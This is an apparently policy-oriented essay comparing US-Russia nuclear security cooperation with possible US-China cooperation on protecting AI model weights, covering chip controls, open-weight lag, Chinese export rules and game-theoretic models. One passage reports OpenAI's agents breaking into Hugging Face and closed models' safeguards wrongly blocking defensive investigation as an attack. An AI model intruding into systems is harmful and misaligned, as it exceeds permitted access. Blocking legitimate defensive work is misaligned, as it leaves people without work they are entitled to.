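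The United States and Russia had long agreed that Iran and North Korea should not have nuclear weapons, but this consensus also weakened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024) describes it as unravelling. Two weeks after the article was published, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

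### Why Russia ended it

Russia's seizure of Crimea explains the timing of the final break, but the breakdown had begun earlier. Russia had decided more than a year before the seizure to let the umbrella agreement lapse. Hudson Institute's *Russia-US Nuclear Cooperation Implodes* points out that the cooperation had also survived earlier disputes over American missile defence and Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. The seizure probably turned a gradual decline into an abrupt halt, and it also made the work harder to defend in Washington.

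Russia also no longer needed the money, since its economy, measured in dollars, had grown about tenfold between 1999 and 2013. In December 2014 it turned down American aid and said it would pay for the work itself. Economic growth made this possible but does not explain why Russia refused the aid then, when the price of oil had fallen by almost half since the summer and the rouble was collapsing.

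Russia's resentment of its unequal status is a better explanation. With relations so bad over Ukraine, Bunn told the American broadcaster PRI (2015), it was "no longer politically sustainable" in Russia to present the country as weak and in need of American help. Rosatom said it would resume cooperation "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit, and respect". This was partly a way to blame Washington, but the implied complaint of unequal treatment fitted the facts, since the Americans had paid for the work and checked the results in Russia for twenty years.

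Resentment of inspection is hard to separate from this, because one-sided access was the most visible sign that the two countries were not equals. Russia also had ordinary military reasons to keep Americans out, and the order in which it ended their access suggests that these reasons mattered. It ended the defence ministry's programme first and then closed the weapons plants to them. The surviving projects mostly concerned foreign reactors or civilian institutes, where the Americans could learn less.

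Both sides also had less to gain by then. The Deep Cuts Commission's *US Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* says they had installed almost all of the planned major equipment, though significant work remained. A thief might still have found a weak point, but the padlocked sheds of 1994 were mostly gone. Russia therefore had some reason to think it could manage alone.

The cooperation ended even though Russia still feared terrorists. In December 2017 Putin thanked Trump by phone for a CIA warning that had helped prevent an attack in St Petersburg. Fear of terrorism could still lead one government to warn the other, although it had not kept American engineers in Russian nuclear plants. Even sharing warnings depended on some trust. On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned publicly that extremists planned to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts. On 19 March Putin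 dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall.

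## How far does the nuclear comparison apply to model weights?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for handling AI as governments handle weapons material. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let one country dominate the rest. Such threats work less well on terrorists, who are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. All states gain from that, they argue, just as rivals gained from keeping fissile material, nerve agents and germs out of terrorists' hands.

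### Controls borrowed from weapons

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence that names the buyer, and the buyer would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips and confirm that discarded ones no longer work. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and switch off in countries where they aren't allowed.

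The paper compares weights to secret knowledge that nobody can take back once it is public, such as a recipe for a biological weapon. Companies would vet employees, let few of them near the weights, and watch for insiders who might leak them, including idealists who think everyone should have the technology. The paper compares companies that offer models as a service to suppliers of synthetic DNA, who screen orders for known pathogens. AI companies would screen users' requests in a similar way.

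Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Nunn-Lugar programme. Washington wanted Russia to keep track of its fissile material because nobody gained from losing it. They suggest that China may likewise start guarding its AI chips if the United States does so first. This argument compares fissile material to chips rather than weights, which makes it easier to defend, since chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

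But AI chips are much more common than bomb material. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), roughly estimates that the United States alone has more than five million. A server that could run a stolen model holds eight of them, or one in 625,000. A first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of the world's 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material, or one part in 80,000. A chip inspector would therefore have to notice the loss of a share about one-eighth as large, in goods that companies buy, rent and resell every day.

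Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights from well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but not from a great power. They think defending against a great power would take years and cripple the companies, partly because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They consider the publication of dangerous weights a potentially far greater threat than theft by a rival state.

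If Chinese spies steal an American model, keeping it from terrorists and criminals also depends on how well they guard their copy. Spy agencies can lose what they hold, as the leak of the NSA's tools showed. The paper even lists stealing weights among the milder ways to check a rival's AI project.

### Doubts from a Track II dialogue

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan argues that the United States and China both have an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks by non-state groups. The paper appeared in January 2026 with replies from other members of a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Zheng Lefeng, who wrote one of the replies, agrees with Chan but doubts that the nuclear system can serve as a model.

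According to Zheng, the system for preventing nuclear terrorism depended on three things. Governments strictly controlled materials and technology. Treaties and export rules made each state responsible for the companies and people on its territory. And the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng says that these experiences "cannot be directly transplanted" to AI, because advanced models are cheap to use, have many civilian purposes, and often cannot be effectively overseen by states.

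The nuclear comparison is weakest for material controls, because model weights are digital files rather than physical material. The other two parts of nuclear cooperation depend less on physical properties. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to police its own companies and citizens, and governments could create a similar duty to guard model weights. They could also agree that terrorists must not have the most dangerous models, but this would require almost nothing of them and so would achieve little by itself.

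Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence scholar, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes arms control easier. Governments have never managed to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, for example.

The nuclear comparison applies only partly to model weights. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily find undeclared ones. But a group with a stolen model doesn't have to train it. It needs only a server or two to run it, and satellites can't distinguish those from the other servers in a commercial data centre.

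### Uranium and weights side by side

| Property | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Weights of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner count it? | Yes, by weighing and measuring | The owner can list its own copies, but not a thief's |
| Can a thief copy it? | No. Making more takes an enrichment plant or a reactor | Yes, as often as the thief likes |
| Can police recover it? | Yes, as in Munich and Prague in 1994 | They can seize a copy, but others may remain |
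| Can a border guard detect it? | Often, with radiation detectors | No |
| Who owns it? | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies |
| How fast does it lose value? | Hardly at all: half of any uranium-235 remains after 700 million years | Within months it is no longer at the frontier, though it can still do whatever it could before |
| What else does a group need to do harm? | A bomb design, engineers and a workshop | Computers and operators; for a biological weapon, also materials and laboratory skill |
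| Can a group do similar harm without it? | No nuclear explosion is possible | Often yes, with more time, more skill or another model |

Copying does the most damage to the comparison. At a uranium store, an accountant can calculate

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

If a thief takes 5 kilograms from a store of 100, the closing stock is 95 and the formula gives 5. The formula gives zero when a thief copies a model, because the developer still has the whole file.

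Accounting for model weights has to track copying rather than the amount in stock. This means listing every machine that holds a copy, logging each time someone reads the files, and measuring how much data leaves the building. A patient thief could still copy the weights slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from an institute in Podolsk in amounts too small to show up in its accounts.

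Project Sapphire has no real counterpart for model weights. Once the American aircraft had left Kazakhstan with the uranium, nobody could steal it from the factory at Ust-Kamenogorsk. A company can move weights to a safer building and delete the old files, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. Buying weights doesn't help either, because the seller could keep a copy, whereas Russia no longer had the 500 tonnes of uranium that the United States paid for.

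Dismantlement doesn't work for model weights for a similar reason. Inspectors could count the missiles Russian workers cut up, but a deleted model leaves nothing to count. Its owner would also have little reason to delete it while it was still earning money. The closest useful measure is to reduce the number of copies before anyone steals one, for example by no longer sending weights to outside partners.

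The protection work carries over much better. AI companies can use the same kinds of locks, alarms and two-person rules as the Russian institutes, and they have far fewer places to guard. The US Department of Energy had to improve security at 243 buildings in the former Soviet Union, while perhaps five American companies hold most of the closed weights that a terrorist would want. The work is ongoing, however, because each new model needs protection. A company can worry less about old models once better ones are freely available.

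Staff vetting also applies to model weights, but it has to look for different motives. Most of the Russian thieves were poor, and science grants and regular wages may have kept others from stealing. Researchers at the leading AI companies are very well paid. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about people who believe that AI should be free, and about researchers who visit a rival country and face pressure from its officials. More money would do little to reduce either risk.

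They also suggest that companies could announce that their weights contain hidden traps that might expose anyone who uses a stolen copy. The announcement might work even if it were a bluff. Such a warning resembles the electronic lock on a warhead, which makes the weapon less useful to a thief without making it harder to steal. But the warning offers weaker protection than a lock, which stops everyone who lacks the code, because it only discourages cautious users.

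A programme to protect model weights would depend on private companies. When the Pentagon and the Department of Energy worked with Russia on nuclear security, they dealt with ministries and state institutes, which could open their sites if Moscow told them to. AI companies compete with one another and regard their security arrangements as secret, so Washington or Beijing would have to pay, persuade or compel them to cooperate.

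Even perfect security for weights would also achieve less than perfect security for uranium would. A group cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but criminals were attacking computers and Aum Shinrikyo made sarin long before frontier models existed. The value of keeping weights from such groups therefore depends on how much the models would add to what the groups can already do.

### A partner that has not asked for help

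Russia in 1992 was poor and wanted help. China has money, capable engineers and several of the world's best AI companies, and it has not asked the United States to help guard anything. American aid would be worth little to Beijing and would look like an excuse for inspections.

The two cases also differ in which side holds most of the dangerous material. In the 1990s the United States feared theft most, and it paid to secure Russia's nuclear stores. In late 2026 the closed models that alarm Beijing, such as Mythos, are in the United States. If the comparison held exactly, China would be offering to pay for better security at Anthropic and asking to check that it worked. No American government would agree to that, which helps explain why Russian officials eventually tired of the 1990s arrangement.

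Moreover, the United States was not trying to steal Russian uranium while it paid for the fences around it, whereas American officials suspect China of wanting American weights. Better security at an American laboratory keeps out Chinese spies as well as terrorists, so the company would be very reluctant to show its design to a Chinese visitor.

China has indicated what kind of cooperation it would accept. In October 2026 its commerce ministry called for dialogue with other countries on the uncontrolled spread of AI technology, based on mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit. Those are almost exactly the terms Rosatom set in 2015 for resuming nuclear work, and the Chinese weapons scientists wanted similar wording in a letter that the US government never sent. A programme in which one side pays and inspects while the other receives would probably never start. The removal of uranium from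 Nigeria is a better precedent, because China and the United States both contributed to it and neither had to open its secret sites to the other.

Pruet and colleagues instead suggest a comparison with the first years of the Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together and governments needed decades and some luck to learn to live with them. Although the suggestion comes from OpenAI, which sells AI and has an interest in how governments see it, it fits the uncertainty about AI better than the nuclear comparison does. Nunn and Lugar knew in 1991 what a warhead could do, but nobody yet knows how cheap it will become to train and run a dangerous model. Pruet and colleagues list that among the questions that determine how fast such abilities spread.

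### What if a similar model is soon free?

The most serious objection to the comparison is that AI companies regularly publish open-weight models nearly as good as their competitors' closed ones, whereas no government gives away plutonium. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had measured an average lag of three months.

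The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 did less well on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

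American government testers reached similar results. CAISI, a centre within the US Commerce Department, judged GLM-5.2 equal in general ability to a closed model released six months earlier, in December 2025, and equal in cyber ability to one released in February. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

A lag this short leaves a thief little time to benefit. Suppose a gang steals a model two months after its release and needs another month to get it running. The gang would be ahead for three months if an open equivalent appeared six months after the release, but for only one month if it appeared after four. It might as well wait for the open model rather than attempt a difficult theft. Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated attack would cost about $85 with the closed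 models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Criminals already use freely available models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. No one can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. On this view, joint security for closed weights does little good if another developer will soon release an open model with much the same capabilities. Controls on chips also become less effective, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* says that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

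The objection is strong, but the lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on tests that their makers keep private, and concludes that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's four-month figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. The analysis also cautions that outside companies often host the open models for such tests and may run them badly, which would lower their scores.

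An average can also hide a large jump. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make the same leap that Mythos made in April. On Epoch AI's October cyber index, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so it matched closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The best open model of the autumn had therefore apparently not caught up with Mythos, the model that most worried governments.

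### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models, who can repair their software before criminals have a model as good. Suppose the number of computers with a given flaw halves every two months as people install the repair. After four months a quarter are still exposed, and after seven months about 9 percent. The halving time is invented, but the example shows why three extra months can matter a great deal.

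This only works if the repairs reach users. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders can lose part of their head start by publishing a repair before they distribute it.

The head start also recurs with each generation of models. If laboratories keep each new model secure from theft for half a year, defenders always have a tool that criminals lack, even though each one eventually becomes ordinary. This only buys time, but much of computer security works the same way.

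Chinese organisations benefit much less. They had no access to Mythos, so the months during which it stayed secret only delayed attackers from getting a better tool. Countries also benefit much less when the threat is a new disease, because they cannot protect their populations as quickly as they can patch software. The fastest vaccines against Covid-19 took almost a year to develop, test and approve, and they were for a virus that scientists had already identified. In biology, a delay of four to seven months helps little unless companies never release the most dangerous models.

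Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Its prospects depend on the two governments that have so far encouraged open release.

### Why both governments like open models

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights, but gained trust, users around the world and a way to compete with American laboratories. President Xi said in a July 2026 speech that "we must … encourage open source and openness" (quoted in Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). But the second of the speech's four points was about risk and control, and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with control.

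The US government sees strategic value in open models and doesn't want to leave their development to China. Its new voluntary scheme for checking certain closed frontier models for cyber risks reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

There is also a security argument for openness. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. CBS News reports that Hugging Face's staff used open models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly classified their work as an attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thinks they are at least as likely to make them harder to develop. His company sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but his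 doubt seems justified for biology, where an open model doesn't give defenders a quick fix.

### Beijing's second thoughts

Chinese policy began to shift in the summer. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos was one reason.

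On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. According to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites, only four Chinese models had reached the size limit by October, and none had used more than about a fifth of the training limit. A company might design its next model to stay just below two trillion parameters.

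The draft would ban some exports outright. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists among them AI that is highly successful at producing malicious code, evading cyber defences or copying itself. His list of banned AI technologies includes no comparable entry for biological abilities, although the ministries separately propose banning exports of certain technology for handling pathogens.

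China's commerce ministry gave the risk from terrorists and criminals as one reason for its proposed export controls on AI technology. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's spokesperson as saying that such tools could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired them. This is better evidence of a shared fear than the September article by China's spy minister, which was mostly about foreign agencies. But that fear was not the only motive, since the same draft restricts solar technology, and ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property.

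The draft also does not stop open release. Models that are already public would stay outside the controls, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source AI, issued almost as soon as a company applies. Colville asks whether this will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is letting the models out for now while making clear that it could stop them. The rules were open for public comment until 15 November and were still a proposal at that point, though companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies.

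By mid-November, according to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba had already released its latest flagship model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their own. Z.ai had checked GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

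These decisions make it more likely, but not certain, that the most dangerous models will stay closed. One company that publishes a strong enough model can undo the caution of all the others, and a company may have kept its weights private mainly to earn more from them. Each closed Chinese model also gives thieves a reason to break into a Chinese company, which gives Washington a direct interest in that company's security.

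## When does a shared fear of third parties outweigh rivalry?

Washington may have an interest in the security of a Chinese AI company and still decide not to help it, because help costs money and might make China stronger. A simple condition puts these considerations together. A government gains from cooperating if

fall in the chance of theft × expected loss per theft > direct cost + advantage given to the rival.

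Theft here means a non-state actor getting the weights of a closed frontier model. The expected loss averages many thefts that do little harm and a few that end in disaster. If one theft in a thousand led to a disaster with a loss of 20,000 units and the others did no harm, the expected loss would be 20 units per theft. The direct cost covers money, equipment and experts' time. The advantage given to the rival is the hardest part to estimate. It includes what the rival learns from the joint work and any added difficulty in spying on it.

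### An example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals or terrorists have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a model from country A and a 10 percent chance of stealing one from country B. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent. Each country can halve its own risk by improving its security.

| Who improves security | Risk in A | Risk in B | Chance of at least one theft |
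|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Only A | 2.5% | 10% | 12.25% |
| Only B | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Both | 2.5% | 5% | 7.4% |

Once A has done its part, B's effort cuts the total risk by another 4.9 percentage points. With an expected loss of 20 units per theft, this reduction is worth about 0.98 units a year to A, and the same to B if a theft harms both countries equally.

Suppose the work in B costs 1.2 units a year. B will not do it alone, because it would spend 1.2 to gain 0.98. But the two countries together gain 1.95, so if A pays 0.4 units of the cost, A gains about 0.58 net and B about 0.18. The Nunn-Lugar programme followed the same reasoning, with the United States paying for fences that Russia would not have built by itself. If the work cost only 0.5 units, B would do it anyway and A would not need to pay.

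Rivalry reduces A's gain from the deal. If the new defences also stop A's spies from learning things worth 0.3 units a year, A's net gain falls to 0.28. If the lost intelligence is worth 0.6 units, A refuses the deal, even though it would have made theft by criminals rarer.

Open-weight models can also reduce the value of B's effort. If a free equivalent appears four months after the theft, the stolen copy adds to the danger for only a third of a year. B's effort is then worth about 0.33 units to A and 0.65 to both countries together. That is less than the effort costs, so it would not be worthwhile however the two countries split the cost.

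The result depends most on the expected loss, which is also what people disagree about most. If one theft in a hundred ended in disaster, rather than one in a thousand, all these benefits would be ten times larger, and the deal would be well worth making even if an equivalent model became freely available after four months.

### When the rival gains more

Political scientists of the realist school doubt that governments consider only their own gains and losses. They argue that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each state has to worry that a partner will later use its gains against it. Joseph Grieco developed this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He said that states might refuse even a deal on which no one would cheat, in answer to scholars who thought that states would cooperate if they could prevent cheating. In a passage quoted by Lieshout,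 he writes that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or limit its commitment if its partners gain more, however large its own gains are.

Grieco also expressed this as a formula for a state's utility, U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap between them. He expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies, and higher in security matters than in trade. The United States and China are long-standing adversaries and AI is a security matter, so by his reasoning k should be high.

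In the example, suppose B has less to fear from gangs and would lose only 10 units per theft. The better security in B is then worth 0.98 units to A but 0.49 to B, so the gap is also 0.49. With k = 1, B's benefit is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, before any costs. China is less exposed to ransomware than the United States, so it might see an agreement against criminals this way. Washington could reduce the gap by bearing more of the cost or by offering something else China wants.

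Duncan Snidal, then at the University of Chicago, replied in 1991 that relative gains matter less than realists claimed. His analysis starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. Snidal agreed that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. But he found that it matters much less if the two states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when more than two states compete.

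A company that guards its own model weights protects its profits and its country whatever the rival does, so guarding them is not a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing information about attacks is closer to one, since each side could withhold most of what it knows and use what it learns to break into the other's systems. Snidal argues that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation less as the number of states grows, but this helps little here because only two countries have leading models.

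*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the AI race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country's best move is to sabotage the other. New superweapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or its spread to others. A separate RAND model suggests that both sides will keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers, which means that each government sees the dangers and knows that the other sees them too.

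The modellers chose the payoffs behind these results, so the results don't show whether the two governments fear misuse that much. They do suggest that fear is not enough for cooperation unless each government believes the other is also afraid. If Beijing worries about terrorists but Washington dismisses its warnings as propaganda, or the other way round, neither will rely on the other.

How much a relative gain matters also depends on what the rival could do with it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI that matches people at most tasks would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He thinks the greater danger is that individuals and small groups will be able to make weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, governments overestimate the advantage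 a rival gains from cooperation and underestimate the expected loss from theft, and both errors make them cooperate too little. But Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government convinced that AI will decide who dominates the world will treat even a small gain for its rival as dangerous.

### The lowest dike

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the weakest-link problem in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each citizen builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone. A citizen who builds a low dike floods himself as well, so he is less tempted to leave the effort to others than he would be with most public goods, such as clean air. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest dike.

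Model theft resembles this if thieves can choose their target. If one gang attacks whichever of the two countries is easier, the yearly risk in the example is 10 percent. It stays at 10 percent if A halves its own risk, but falls to 5 percent if B halves its risk. A would then reduce the danger more by spending its next dollar on security in B's laboratories than in its own. But not all thieves can choose. A disgruntled employee can only steal from his own employer, and a group that needs the best hacking model will attack the company that has it.

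Experiments suggest that two parties coordinate better than many when everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had students play a game of this kind. Groups of 14 to 16 soon sank to the minimum effort, while most pairs who played together repeatedly reached the maximum. Only two governments would have to agree on AI security, which helps. But each speaks for several companies and agencies, and a model can be stolen if just one company is careless.

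### Colluding against third parties

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against third parties during the Cold War, although these were other states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the two superpowers enforced it somewhat like a cartel, by jointly pressuring countries that would not join or comply. They could manage this only because most countries complied voluntarily.

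According to *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the superpowers colluded against nuclear proliferation partly to share the burden and partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. Washington would have lost out if it had stopped its allies from building bombs while Moscow armed its own. Both had also learned that an ally with a bomb is harder to control. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China tested one in 1964, after breaking with Moscow.

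The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that this explanation leaves out too much. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the superpowers' ability, by the late 1960s, to destroy each other, which forced both to accept the existing order in Europe. In his view, both governments put strategy ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted. American policy on Pakistan supports this view. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

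The cartel theory fits stolen weights poorly because governments can't put diplomatic pressure on a terrorist group. It fits open-weight models better. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing the most dangerous models and China did not, the American companies would lose customers and terrorists could download a Chinese model. Each government therefore has a reason to restrain its own companies only if the other does the same.

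### Locks that also stop spies

The United States gave up very little by helping Russia lock up plutonium, because it had no wish to steal it. But rivals may want to steal each other's model weights. American intelligence agencies would presumably like to know exactly what the best closed Chinese model can do, and they could find out from a copy. Chinese agencies have at least as much reason to want the weights of Mythos. A defence that keeps criminals out of a rival's laboratory may also keep out a government's own spies, so a government that plans to steal from the laboratory has little reason to help protect it.

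Governments face the same conflict at home. The NSA reportedly used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before telling Microsoft, while American hospitals and companies ran the vulnerable software. If an agency will leave its own citizens exposed so that it can keep spying, it is unlikely to give up a way into a Chinese AI company to reduce a shared danger.

Sabotage creates a similar conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the great powers to restrain each other with threats of sabotage, and better security would weaken those threats. Mueller, who examines how to prevent such attacks, writes in Kreps and colleagues, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." But he also says many measures that help an AI programme survive an attack pose little or no threat to others, and he calls the ability to trace attacks "unequivocally desirable".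 He is writing about sabotage, but much of his argument also applies to theft.

The conflict is also smaller for modest security improvements than for ambitious ones. SL3 on RAND's scale is meant to stop criminals but not leading intelligence agencies. If a Chinese company rose from SL2 to SL3, a gang would find it much harder to break in, and the NSA only somewhat harder. Washington could welcome that improvement and still oppose a rise to SL5. This compromise works only while criminals are much less skilled than states. If AI gives gangs the abilities that only states have now, companies will need SL4 or SL5 to stop them, and spies will lose their access too.

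Cooperation would be even more awkward if Chinese spies had already stolen American weights, because Beijing would have to admit the theft before anyone could discuss how to store the files.

American aid to Pakistan is a precedent for helping a partner secure something it fears the helper might steal. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal, as The New York Times revealed in 2007. Pakistan accepted helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment. It would not let Americans near the weapons, partly because many Pakistanis believed that Washington had plans to seize them in a crisis. Its officers also suspected that American electronic locks might contain a hidden switch to disable a warhead. The programme went ahead because the equipment was ordinary and the Americans accepted that they could not check how Pakistan used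 all of it, which Congress had never allowed in Russia.

### Inspections that reveal too much

If one side wants to check what the other does, its inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that their government could use the information in an attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes the difficulty of meeting both as the main obstacle to arms control.

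Their mathematical model makes the lower limit precise. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state keeps its promise if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other power notices a failed attempt. S is what the cheat loses if the agreement collapses, G is what a successful cheat gains, and k is the cost of trying. With the invented values λ = 0.2, S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1, the right side is 9 and the left side is 4 + 16τ, so inspectors must be able to notice at least 31 percent of failed attempts.

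Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when cheating has succeeded, because a state with a new weapon wants others to know about it. A state that has secretly copied a rival's weights would rather hide it. Suppose the two powers promise not to steal from each other, and each theft is discovered with probability τ, whether or not it succeeds. The left side is then 20τ, and the necessary detection rate rises to 45 percent. If any detection rate above 40 percent required inspectors to see enough to break in themselves, the powers could agree on weapons but not on weights.

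Iraq is the best illustration. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's bodyguard, so inspecting it would have shown how to reach him. American officials took his refusals as proof that he had weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003.

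A government may also refuse inspection because it is ashamed of what inspectors would find. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had. An AI company with poor security has the same reason to keep inspectors out, since a list of its weak points would help thieves. Companies with the weakest security may therefore be the least willing to accept help.

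In the 1987 treaty banning their land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check each other's compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories, so the negotiators settled for narrower access. At one Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

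### Would a state hand over a model?

Governments might not need to cooperate if fear of retaliation already kept states from passing dangerous models to terrorists. Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that this fear does keep states from passing on nuclear weapons, because a leader would use terrorists for a nuclear attack only if he could stay anonymous, which they argue he couldn't.

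They base this on the record of ordinary terrorism. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center summary of their work, reports that investigators have identified the perpetrators of 73 percent of high-casualty attacks, and of 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Tracing the group to its sponsor would then be easy, because few states sponsor terrorists and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Pakistan was the only sponsor that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A leader would also entrust such a weapon only to a group he had worked with for years, and investigators would suspect that group first.

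Lieber and Press write about deliberate transfer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) that a terrorist might still get a weapon another way. Michael Levi, who studied the same question for the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes transfers a government has authorised from breaches of its security. Threats can discourage a government from authorising a transfer, but they can only encourage it to guard its stores better against a breach.

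Parts of the argument still hold for copied files. Lieber and Press say that investigators solve most cases through intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies rather than laboratory analysis of the weapon. Those methods would also work on terrorists who used AI. A government that gave a model to a group it sponsors would still risk exposure, and the group might use the model against it.

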